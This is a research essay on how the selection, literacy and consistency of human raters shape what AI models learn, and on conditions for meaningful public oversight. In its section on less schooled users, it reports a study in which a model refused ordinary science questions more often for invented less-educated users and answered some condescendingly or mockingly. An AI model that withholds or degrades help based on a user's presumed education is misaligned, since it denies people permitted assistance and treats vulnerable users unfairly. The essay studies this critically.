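Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random. Designers may also want their system to follow the community's standards rather than their own taste. They should then choose raters who know those standards, whether or not those raters agree with them.

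Using many human raters does not by itself make a system democratic. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that RLHF is a technique for putting values into a system, and either experts or the affected public could choose those values. The same is true of training from a written constitution.

### A dose, a political question and a reading level

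A developer should choose people who know about medicines to judge whether an answer gives a safe dose, and may exclude those who don't, because this is a question of fact. Having a degree in any subject is the wrong test, since a historian has no special knowledge of paracetamol. The exclusion should apply only to questions of medical fact. A pharmacist can say whether 5 ml twice a day is safe for a child of four, but a parent who reads with difficulty may be better able to judge whether the answer makes clear that the second dose has to wait until evening.

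Coyne's example of political controversy is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Joe Biden won, and no vote among raters could change that. But whether a model answers affects political debate, so Coyne thinks developers should seek binding input from the public. This is a good reason to let a public body decide which topics an assistant should avoid, but a weaker reason to let it suppress a settled fact, since a majority that dislikes a result could vote to hide it.

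If raters do have authority over such a question, a reading test would exclude people with an equal right to decide. It would be better to allow help with reading, as US election law does. Under a federal law reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Supplemental Provisions* (2023), a voter who cannot read or write may choose anyone to help them except their employer or an agent of their employer or union. A developer could likewise let raters choose anyone who doesn't work for the developer to read the material to them.

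Coyne leaves questions of style, such as whether a model should sound excited or neutral, mainly to the designers, guided by some evidence about what customers like. No tone is objectively correct, and a company has an interest in how its product talks to people, so outsiders have no moral claim to be consulted.

That seems right for tone, but reading level is different because it affects who can use the answer. If an assistant explains how to appeal against an eviction in long, dense paragraphs that only people at Level 3 or above in literacy can read reliably, many of the tenants who need the explanation won't be able to use it. Coyne does not discuss this case, but notes that "helpfulness" includes complexity as well as correctness, and recommends judging such qualities separately.

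A developer can also test whether people can understand an answer. It could give the eviction answer to 50 adults with low literacy and ask each of them for the deadline and the court's address. For this test, the developer would be right to select people with low reading skill and leave out strong readers.

The test would not determine how much detail to give up for clarity. A company that sells a research tool to lawyers can reasonably make that choice itself. It has a weaker claim to do so if a council makes tenants report repairs through the company's assistant, because the tenants can't switch to another. Models can rewrite an answer in simpler words on request, which reduces the conflict between detail and clarity, but only for users who know to ask and are willing to.

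### The argument for exclusion

The general argument for choosing judges by skill has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Judging AI answers takes skill.
2. People without that skill make more mistakes.
3. Their mistakes harm everyone who relies on the system.
4. Developers should therefore choose judges by skill.

Political philosophers have long debated a similar argument about voting, and John Stuart Mill accepted most of it in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He thought that nearly every adult should have a vote but that educated people should have two or more. He argued that when two people disagree about a matter that concerns them both, one has to give way, and it is worse for the wiser to yield to the more ignorant. If the matter affects only one person, he thought that person may decide, however foolish others think the choice.

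Mill would also have refused the vote to anyone who could not read, write and do basic arithmetic. His test was to copy an English sentence and solve a proportion problem, such as finding the price of five yards of cloth when three yards cost twelve shillings. Most adults with low literacy by the OECD's definition could probably copy the sentence, so his test was far easier than Meta's for Llama 2's raters. He said society must first make schooling available to everyone.

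Judging an AI's answer about a dose or a debt calculation takes skill, but many judgments about AI answers depend on values. Steingrüber and Baum argue that reasonable people disagree so deeply about values that nobody can simply show which rules for an AI system are correct, so a developer cannot identify experts on values the way it can identify pharmacists. They divide the work into finding the relevant considerations, weighing them and reaching an overall verdict, and suggest that different people could do different parts. For instance, tenants could list what matters to them in advice about eviction, and housing lawyers could add legal risks the tenants had missed.

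In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the American philosopher David Estlund challenges the premise about mistakes. Epistocracy means rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund grants that a better-educated population would tend to govern itself more wisely, but denies that this justifies giving educated people more power than others. Educated people may also differ from everyone else in ways that cancel the benefit of their education.

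Suppose raters judge whether an answer about welfare benefits would leave a claimant worse off. In this invented example, education helps them judge correctly, but having claimed benefits helps more.

| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share who have claimed benefits | 20% | 60% |
| Accuracy of those who have claimed | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy of those who have not | 50% | 45% |
| Overall accuracy | 56% | 63% |

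Graduates are five percentage points more accurate than non-graduates with the same experience. But graduates as a group are seven points less accurate than non-graduates, so a developer who accepted only graduates would get less accurate judgments.

The developer could respond by recruiting more graduates who have claimed benefits. Estlund considers this kind of repair, in which a government corrects the educated group for race, class and gender. He replies that the group could still have a bias that nobody can measure or that nobody has thought of. He doesn't need to prove that such a bias exists, because he holds that political power must rest on grounds no reasonable person could reject, and he thinks the history of privileged groups makes it reasonable to suspect a hidden bias.

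Critics can fairly say that this sets a very low bar for objections, since almost any arrangement can be suspected of an unknown bias. Estlund accepts that the same doubt applies to the claim that victims of injustice understand justice better than others, because their experience may also have harmed their judgment in some ways. His objection therefore also applies to the argument that raters with low literacy should have authority because they supposedly see more clearly. Those raters' claim to an equal say has to rest on fairness instead.

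The objection is much weaker against a direct test of accuracy. If a developer gives pharmacists and others 200 doses whose safety is known, any bias that affects these judgments will show up in their scores, even if no one can name it. But the test has to resemble the real task. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, extend Estlund's point by arguing that choosing voters for their observed competence will often itself produce a biased group. A dosing quiz could have a similar effect if it covered only textbook cases and selected people who know little about how patients actually take their medicine.

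Jason Brennan, a contemporary American philosopher, is the strongest defender of the premise about harm. He argues that people have a right to competent decisions from those with power over them. An ignorant jury wrongs the defendant it convicts, even if the court chose the jurors fairly, and Brennan thinks citizens can make the same complaint about ignorant voters. One of his proposals is a council whose members must pass an exam. His argument is persuasive for questions about doses, because a child poisoned by a bad answer is no better off if the raters were representative.

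But leaving people out can also cause harm. Mill warned that rulers, however honest, are usually too busy to think much about people they can safely ignore. Yet he wanted to bar anyone who had recently received poor relief from voting, which would have excluded the people most affected by the relief system. Similarly, an AI developer might overlook confusing benefits advice if none of its raters had ever needed benefits.

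Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify excluding less skilled raters, because a developer could instead train them, give them more time or split up the question. It could also give skilled raters more weight, as Mill proposed for voters, though he insisted that the privileged group must never be able to outvote everyone else. In the United States, 43% of adults have at least an associate degree. Giving these graduates two votes each would break Mill's rule, since for every 100 adults they would have 86 votes and the others 57. The rule would allow them at most about 1.3 votes each. In LaMDA's pool of safety raters, 77% had such a degree, so graduates could outvote the rest without any extra weight.

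Brennan has also discussed a statistical alternative in which everyone votes, answers a short quiz and gives some personal details. Analysts then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had done well on the quiz. A developer could try this with preference data that records each rater's background and test score. This would keep low-scoring raters in the pool, but the estimate would correct only for recorded characteristics, and whoever wrote the quiz would have great influence.

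### Literacy tests for voters

Literacy tests in the American South show how a test of skill can serve another purpose. According to the Supreme Court's 1966 opinion in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, seven southern states, beginning in 1890, adopted tests designed to stop Black citizens from voting. More than two thirds of Black adults in each of these states could not read or write, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. The states also let white people who could not read qualify in other ways, such as by owning property or showing "good character".

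Officials then applied the tests unequally. They often excused white applicants, gave them easy versions or helped them with the answers, while they typically required Black applicants to pass hard versions without help or error. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose only from 4.4% to 6.4% between 1954 and 1964. In the county that includes Selma, Alabama, four years of federal lawsuits raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 of voting age.

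Mill foresaw part of this danger. He thought it better to give everyone the vote, or even to refuse it to everyone, than to let an official decide person by person. But even a fairly marked test would have excluded a much larger share of Black adults than of white adults, because the states had given Black people worse schooling. Estlund adds that such a test makes collective decisions worse, even if those who pass it mean well, because it excludes people who know things the remaining voters don't.

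The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests only in certain places, mainly those that had used a test in 1964 and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted that year, though it is often said to have outlawed them, as in the National Archives' *Voting Rights Act*. Congress extended the ban to the whole country for five years in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975. Oregon, Texas, Arizona and Idaho challenged parts of the 1970 law, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *Oregon v. Mitchell*, but the Supreme Court upheld the ban. The present law also forbids states to require any level of education for voting, so even a fair test would be illegal.

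Unlike voting, paid rating work for OpenAI is not a right, and an applicant who fails a reading test for it keeps every political right. Employers commonly test for skills that a job needs. A developer can also check a rater's answers about doses against known facts, which is impossible with a ballot. And there is no evidence that developers designed their screening to keep out a racial group, as the southern states did with their literacy tests for voters.

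The comparison with voting is closer when developers give raters authority, or claim to. If a company says that the public chose its model's rules, but used a reading test to decide who counted as the public, it has done something like imposing the literacy tests for voters that Congress banned. When Congress required election materials in minority languages, it found that unequal educational opportunities had contributed to high illiteracy and low turnout. A test of written English for raters could also pass on the effects of poor schooling, though in a milder form, even if the developer meant no harm and marked every paper fairly.

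### The case against public control

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that these calls rest on weak grounds because they don't answer a real need to make AI decisions legitimate, and that public participation would partly duplicate existing government. He also argues that participation would use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, create new moral blind spots and fail to address the injustices that prompted the calls. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

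The credit card example partly supports him. A cardholder with the wrong total would probably gain more from a financial regulator who could order the company to correct its assistant than from a place among a thousand raters. Participation also takes time, which the people with the most to lose from bad advice may not have. But to find out which answers mislead people, a regulator still needs evidence from people who struggle with percentages, whether or not they have any authority.

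Designers' property rights also count against public control. A company's reputation depends on what its model writes, and Coyne thinks the company may even have a free speech interest in that writing. These are good reasons to let companies choose their product's personality, but poor reasons to let them decide alone how a benefits office's only assistant treats claimants.

The law can keep a company liable for its product whoever helped to design it, so a developer can be held responsible for harm even when raters have authority. This addresses a related worry, that nobody will take the blame when many people share the decisions. Responsibility stays with the developer when raters only extend the designers' views, but if raters have authority, the developer can say that it was right not to interfere.

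Recent replies defend public involvement without claiming that it is always best. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks and argue mainly against rejecting it too early.

Steingrüber and Baum are more doubtful about public control. They think the most promising case for it is that developers may otherwise coerce users by building in values the users don't share. Their example is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. To make this case, supporters would have to show that such coercion happens, that it is wrong, that a democratic process would make it legitimate, and that experts could not avoid it in some other way.

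Each step is open to challenge. If users can easily buy the meat themselves or switch to another assistant, nobody has coerced them, so having many competing assistants with different values might solve the problem without a vote. A democratic process also needs rules about who votes and how, which people may reasonably reject. If the public can agree only on a few vague principles, someone else will have to fill in the rest.

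Experts could also use a method for acting under moral uncertainty, which Steingrüber and Baum take from other philosophers. They would assign each moral view a probability, multiply it by how good or bad an action is on that view, and add up the results. Suppose a developer gives a 60% probability to a view on which answering a certain question scores +10, and 40% to one on which it scores −20. The total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. If refusing scores zero, the assistant should refuse, even though the view in favour of answering is more likely to be right. But someone still has to choose the probabilities and put the two views on the same scale, and a small group of experts may be no better at that than anyone else.

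Steingrüber and Baum conclude that, at least for some uses, the best approach may combine expert judgment, public input on selected questions and measures to prevent a few similar assistants from dominating. But competition may protect some people less than others. To switch assistants because of their values, users have to notice what their current one refuses or leaves out, find an alternative and understand how it differs. These steps usually involve reading, so adults with low literacy are more likely to be unable to leave their first assistant, whatever its values.

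## Whose values the trained model takes on

A model's values here are its tendencies on questions with no single correct answer, such as whether to mention faith to a grieving person or how much detail to give someone in debt. People who cannot easily switch assistants have to live with the values of the one they have. Those values could come from four groups: the people who wrote the pre-training text, the raters, the designers and the users.

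A model's resemblance to a group is, on its own, weak evidence of where its tendencies came from. A model that answers survey questions much as American graduates do may do so because of raters with degrees, websites that graduates wrote, or designers who think as graduates do. Changing one source while holding the others fixed gives better evidence.

| Possible source | How it could shape the model | Comparison that would isolate it |
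|---|---|---|
| Authors of the pre-training text | Patterns learned before any rating | Same preference data, different pre-trained models |
| Raters | Choices between answers | Same pre-trained model and instructions, different raters |
| Designers | Choice of text, raters, instructions and answers to compare | Same raters, different instructions or answers |
| Users | Ratings of answers; what they reveal about themselves | Same model with and without their ratings; same question from different users |

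The influence of designers is the hardest to isolate, because they also choose the training text, hire the raters and decide how to use users' ratings. Outside researchers cannot retrain a commercial model with different raters, so they mostly compare models that differ in several ways at once, or run small experiments on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Survey answers before and after human feedback

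The best-known comparison with the public is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by Pew Research, a US polling organisation, and put them to nine models. It then compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The measure of similarity runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for the order of the options. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses the first. A model that always chooses the second is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 0.67. A model that always chooses the last scores 0.

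The table compares two OpenAI models. Davinci had only been pre-trained, while text-davinci-003 had also learned from human feedback.

| Schooling of the group | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.117 |
| High-school graduate | 0.790 | 0.690 | 0.100 |
| Some college, no degree | 0.790 | 0.700 | 0.090 |
| College graduate | 0.780 | 0.710 | 0.070 |
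| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.059 |

Davinci's answers were closest to those of people who had not finished high school. The later model, text-davinci-003, resembled every education group less than davinci did, but the fall was smallest for postgraduates, so its answers were closest to theirs.

Much of the general fall probably occurred because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while people in any group disagree among themselves. Its answers on approval of Joe Biden, for example, were almost unanimous. One would expect this if training turns a modest majority into nearly uniform behaviour.

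Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to text-davinci-003, who were liberal, well-off and well educated, fit the published profile of InstructGPT's contractors. They also caution that OpenAI has not said who rated answers for its later products. Raters may not explain the whole change from davinci to text-davinci-003, because text-davinci-003 was built on a different pre-trained model.

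Two models from another developer, AI21 Labs, allow a cleaner comparison because the study tested both the tuned model and the pre-trained model it started from. Before tuning, the similarity score was 0.827 for people without a high-school education and 0.788 for postgraduates. After tuning, the scores were 0.812 and 0.789. The gap in favour of the less educated group narrowed from 0.039 to 0.023 but did not reverse. Both pairs of models suggest that tuning shifts a model's answers towards those of more educated people, but the size of the shift is uncertain, and neither comparison shows whether raters or designers caused it.

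### What a reward model inherits

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 of the Pew questions and converted the scores into probabilities. On average, the results best matched people from the American South with less formal education. If educated raters were the main influence, the models should have matched educated people most closely.

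These results are not enough to conclude that these people shaped the models. The seven models' rankings of educational groups agreed less closely than their rankings of income groups, with average correlations of 0.42 and 0.91. The method could also produce a match by accident. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, its probabilities will be nearly even, and it will look most like whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions. The same caution applies to the pre-trained models that Santurkar and colleagues tested.

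Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence about pre-training in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They held the raters' choices fixed and tested whether the language model on which a reward model is built affects its scores. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as a possible answer. In earlier work, two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data gave their highest scores to different words: variations of "Love" for the one built on Google's Gemma, and variations of "Freedom" for the one built on Meta's Llama.

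Christian and colleagues found a similar pattern across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. The Llama group gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma group to words about relationships. The pre-trained language models already differed in the same way before any training on preferences.

The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. With a different dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A developer who recruits a broader group of raters may therefore need a great many of their judgments to outweigh what the model has already learned.

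The experiment establishes that identical choices by raters can produce reward models with different values. But it used one-word answers, which are far from the advice that people ask assistants for, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" has no obvious connection with schooling. The models' values need not be ones that the people who wrote the text would endorse as a group, because the developer decides which text to include and how often to repeat it. People who rarely write online presumably have little influence on that text.

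Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, also suspect pre-training. They compared four small Llama and Qwen models with human judgments of offensive and violent posts, and all four diverged from some of the same demographic groups. Two companies built these models, so a shared cause is likely. But the models had also been through post-training, so that cause could be similar habits among designers rather than similar text.

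### Choosing the answers that raters see

Designers have a less visible influence through the answers they show raters. In their survey of 15,000 people, Zhang and colleagues placed preferences on two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely on both scales in all five countries. The answers all 21 models gave in English fell almost entirely toward the secular and self-expressive ends, where only 41% of people's preferences fell.

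A model did most of this scoring, but its labels matched those made by hand 80% to 91% of the time, so scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The slant was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models leaned towards tradition and security.

When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. The figure rose to 60% when they told the model to write four answers that represented diverse values. The models had evidently learned to write traditional answers from their training text but rarely did so by default. Designers could therefore determine, with one sentence of instructions, whether religious raters had a traditional answer to choose.

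The usual way of sampling answers from a model also limits what later training can achieve. Zhang and colleagues applied four common methods to PRISM's conversations, and none reliably taught a model the less common values. All four did much better when the candidate answers varied more.

### When a representative pool still fails a minority

A single model can serve a large minority badly even when the answers are varied and the raters are representative. In an invented example, a developer shows raters two correct explanations of how to appeal against an eviction, one dense and complete, the other plain but without some rare exceptions. Skilled readers choose the dense answer 80% of the time, and low-skilled readers choose it 20% of the time.

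If 10% of the raters are low-skilled, the dense answer wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices exactly will score it ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05, higher than the other answer. If the developer then recruits a pool in which 31% are low-skilled, the OECD average for adults with low literacy or numeracy, the dense answer's share falls to 0.69 × 80% + 0.31 × 20% = 61.4%, and the score gap falls to 0.46.

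The representative pool more than halves the gap, but the dense answer still scores higher. With these preferences, the plain answer would score higher only if low-skilled readers made up more than half of the pool. Training then magnifies the remaining gap. Suppose the starting model writes the two answers equally often and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that starting point, is 0.1. In the ideal case, a tenant who needs the plain answer would get it about once in 35,000 times with the original pool and once in 105 times with the representative one.

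A representative pool matters more when opinion is close. If skilled readers chose the dense answer only 60% of the time, it would win 56% of comparisons in the original pool but 47.6% in the representative one, so the plain answer would become the favourite. Developers therefore have good reason to recruit representative pools, but recruitment only changes which answer the majority prefers and does nothing for the people who wanted the other one.

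### Remedies and what they cost

The following table shows the share of each group who would get the answer they prefer under several possible policies in the eviction example, where 31% of adults are low-skilled.

| Policy | Skilled readers | Low-skilled readers | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense answer for everyone | 80% | 20% | 61.4% |
| Plain answer for everyone | 20% | 80% | 38.6% |
| Each answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
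| Dense for skilled readers, plain for the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Each person's own choice | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Weighting is the cheapest way to correct a pool that does not match the population, because it requires no new recruitment. In the original pool, each low-skilled rater would count 3.1 times (31/10) and each skilled rater about 0.77 times (69/90). This reproduces the 61.4% but makes the estimate less certain, because it relies more heavily on a small group of raters. By the usual formula from survey statistics, 1,000 raters weighted this way give about as much information as 671 unweighted ones. The developer also has to know which raters are low-skilled.

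Weighting can improve on the top row of the table only if it goes beyond matching the population. In the representative pool, the plain answer would win if each low-skilled rater counted as more than about 2.2 raters, but the developer would then be giving most adults the answer they like less. This could be justified if a tenant who cannot follow the dense answer loses a home, while a skilled reader who gets the plain one is only irritated. A preference record contains only the rater's choice, so the developer would need other evidence of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

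Another approach is to change the goal of training. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, mention a method called MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do as well as possible for the worst-served group instead of the average person. With only these two answers, the best it can do is give each one half the time. Low-skilled readers would then get their preferred answer 50% of the time instead of 20%, while the figure for all adults would fall from 61.4% to 50%. Someone also has to decide which groups count. If the developer defines groups only by gender and region, the method will not detect that low-skilled readers are badly served.

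The sacrifice is necessary partly because there are only two answers to choose from. A third might start with the deadline and the court's address in plain words and put the rare exceptions underneath. Many people in both groups might prefer it, but neither weighting nor a new training goal can lead the model to it if it isn't among the candidates. Writing better candidates seems the most promising first step here, because it need not make anyone worse off.

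Some researchers would instead correct raters' judgments for bias. Raters often favour longer answers, for example, which a developer may regard as a fault. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) assigns each rater a number for how strongly they favour a stated feature such as length. Training estimates these numbers together with the model, so the model learns less from choices that the bias already explains.

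The first test of the correction used 60 simulated raters, who favoured answers signed with certain kinds of name. The model had used favoured and unfavoured kinds equally often, but after ordinary training it used the favoured kind 96% of the time. The correction removed 81% to 95% of that shift. With judgments from 227 real people, it removed about half of the increase in answer length that ordinary training caused, with no loss in judged quality.

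The eviction example shows the limits of such a correction. A group that chooses the dense answer 80% of the time acts as if that answer's score were 1.39 higher, and a group that chooses it 20% of the time acts as if the score were 1.39 lower, a difference of 2.77 between the groups. But the choices fit equally well if skilled readers like density, if low-skilled readers dislike it, or both. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, votes can show how raters' biases differ but not how much bias they all share, because a shared bias affects votes exactly as real quality does. The developer has to settle that question in some other way, and Ferrara and colleagues call it a normative decision.

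The last two rows of the table do best because different people get different answers. One way to do this is to give each group its own model, but each one has to be trained, tested for safety and maintained. A single model that adapts to each user takes less work to maintain, but it needs information about what each user wants. The obvious shortcut is to guess this from the user's age, gender, race and schooling.

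Demographic facts are a poor shortcut for predicting a person's judgments. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, collected 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people on five tasks, such as rating the politeness of an email or the safety of a conversation. They trained a language model to predict each person's ratings, with and without four demographic facts about that person. The facts helped when the training data included other ratings by the same people, but gave almost no advantage when it didn't.

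The researchers traced the difference to raters with unusual combinations of characteristics. If only one rater in a dataset is an Asian woman in her sixties with a high-school education, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it without learning anything about other people like her. Real differences between groups can still exist. Graduates can be slightly stricter about politeness on average, as they were in the POPQUORN study, even though any particular graduate is hard to predict.

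None of the four facts measures reading skill, which might predict a preference for plain answers much better. But even in the eviction example, where the two groups differ enormously, one person in five would get the wrong version. Telling a model which group the user belongs to doesn't work reliably either. Santurkar and colleagues found that most language models then came somewhat closer to that group's survey answers, but all the inequalities between groups remained. Elle found almost no benefit with reward models.

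An assistant can avoid guessing what people want by asking them. It could give the plain answer first and offer more detail, so that nobody has to declare a reading level or know what to request. Skilled readers would need an extra click, but the developer would not have to train several models. This approach would not suit every disagreement, because it is harder to politely offer someone a more religious answer than a more detailed one.

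### Ratings that change

All these remedies assume that a rating reflects a reasonably stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion on the spot.

One PRISM participant saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored the same reply to the same message twice, with scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. Some of these differences may have other explanations. PRISM's participants could not see the number their slider recorded, and they often rated several replies side by side, so a greeting might reasonably score lower next to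 a better one.

Most of the argument about consequences relies on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Ghafouri and colleagues divided these people into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The less consistent half was more permissive, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took the majority's view of whether it was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

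The paper's appendix makes the 18.6% figure harder to interpret. Compared with the full pool's verdicts, 17 reversed when only consistent raters voted and 11 reversed when only inconsistent raters did. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 requests, while the total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150, so the figure may combine both comparisons. The 11 reversals also suggest that some verdicts were so close that almost any change in the pool could reverse them. Filtering clearly affected the labels, but probably less than the 18.6% figure suggests.

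A larger problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency in this analysis. They grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and checked whether each person's ratings varied less within a theme than across a random selection of requests. They did not ask people the same question twice. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a request for a crisis helpline and 95 to a request for methods of self-harm. That distinction is sensible, but the measure counts the spread as inconsistency, and it would count someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm as consistent.

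Excluding "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove people who pay attention to the details of a request and keep people who react to its topic. That would also fit the finding that the consistent half was stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that unstable judgments are biased towards being permissive, but the data seem to fit either explanation.

Some of the remaining inconsistency may come from people who found the form hard. In a separate test on pairs of similar requests, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version about raising its power output. The researchers classify this as a preference made up on the spot. But someone who knows nothing about reactors could easily take the second request for an ordinary question about efficiency. That person would have a stable view that sabotage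 is harmful but would not have recognised the sabotage.

The available data do not show how common this is. Among 97 of the raters, schooling did not predict inconsistency. The estimated effect of education was 0.008 on a scale where typical scores were a little below 1, and it was smaller than its margin of error. This is mild evidence against the idea that filtering mainly removes people with less schooling. But the study included no reading test, so weak readers could still be more likely to be filtered out.

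A developer could check whether contradictory answers come from a confusing form or an unsettled view by asking each rater some questions twice, first in the usual wording and later in plainer words or read aloud. If raters contradict themselves in the original wording but not in the plain one, the form is the problem and the developer should rewrite it. If they contradict themselves in both, they may have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add about 5% to the cost of a rating project, which is cheap compared with training on the wrong labels.

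Filtering without such a check could undo much of the benefit of recruiting a representative pool, even if the developer only means to remove noise. Suppose a consistency filter removes 60% of the low-skilled readers and 20% of the others from the representative pool in the eviction example. Low-skilled readers then make up 18% of the pool instead of 31%, and the dense answer's share rises from 61.4% to 69%, which eliminates more than half of the benefit.

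Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend that developers publish each person's judgment instead of only the average or the majority's choice. They distinguish errors, such as a misread instruction, from legitimate differences between people, and accept that the two are hard to separate in practice. With the individual judgments, someone else can at least test whether a filter removed mistakes or a point of view.

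### What less schooled users receive

Even users who have no say over a model's training can influence its answers by what they reveal about themselves, and this can work against them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short biographies of invented users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all current in 2024.

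In one experiment, each pair of biographies had the same country, hobbies and writing style but different levels of education. The table gives the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| User described | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
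| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Of the three models, GPT-4 showed no significant effect. Llama did worse with any biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so any irrelevant text may have hurt its performance. Claude did somewhat worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian, although it could clearly answer most of the questions.

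Some of Claude's failures were refusals. Across the main experiments, it declined about 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. It told one of these users that a question seemed outside the experience of someone from a small village. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged about 44% of the refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English.

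These results probably exaggerate what real users experienced. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and some are caricatures, such as a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and a Russian villager who loves fishing. Few people introduce themselves like that before asking a question. The models are also long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. The risk is still relevant, because assistants that remember earlier conversations can build a similar picture of a user without any introduction.

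Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback may be partly responsible. Raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, and a model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem similar to those raters. The experiment did not test this, and stereotypes in the pre-training text are another plausible cause. Either way, the models were responding to an assumption about what less schooled users could understand or ought to know, rather than taking on those users' values.

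A milder form of this may occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in 2026 that the sophistication of answers closely follows that of prompts. This could help someone who reads with difficulty, since a simple question would get a reply they can follow. But it would put them at a disadvantage if the reply were also less complete or less accurate.

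A developer can test for that loss by asking the same question in different ways. One version might read "landlord wants me out what do I do", and another set out the type of tenancy and the date of the notice in formal English. The answer to the first can be shorter, and may need to include a question about the date of the notice. But the tenant should learn from either answer that there is a deadline, how to find it and where to get help.

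## What makes oversight by ordinary people meaningful

A tenant who notices that an assistant has left out a deadline can help other tenants only if someone with power over the assistant listens. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a person needs to notice a fault and do something about it.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their view, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

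- causal power, meaning an available action that would really change the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and know which action would reduce it
- self-control, meaning the ability to choose that action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk.

They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and say effectiveness is a matter of degree. They also argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. So if it would be unfair to blame the overseer for missing a fault, because the overseer could not have seen or stopped it, the oversight was not effective.

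The conditions need two changes to fit ordinary people. First, epistemic access should be split into seeing what a system does and understanding it, because a person can have one without the other. The cardholder sees the £1,240 figure but misses the mistake in it, while a statistician who could find the mistake may never see the answer. Second, self-control is too weak a condition, because Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one. On their account, a claimant who can appeal only by going three months without income has the power to appeal. It seems better to require that people are free to use their power without serious harm to themselves. Meaningful oversight by ordinary people then requires access, understanding, power and freedom.

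The conditions for meaningful oversight can affect one another. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash than those with one. This finding is about how people felt, not how many faults they caught. But people who don't expect to change anything may also have less reason to learn how a system works.

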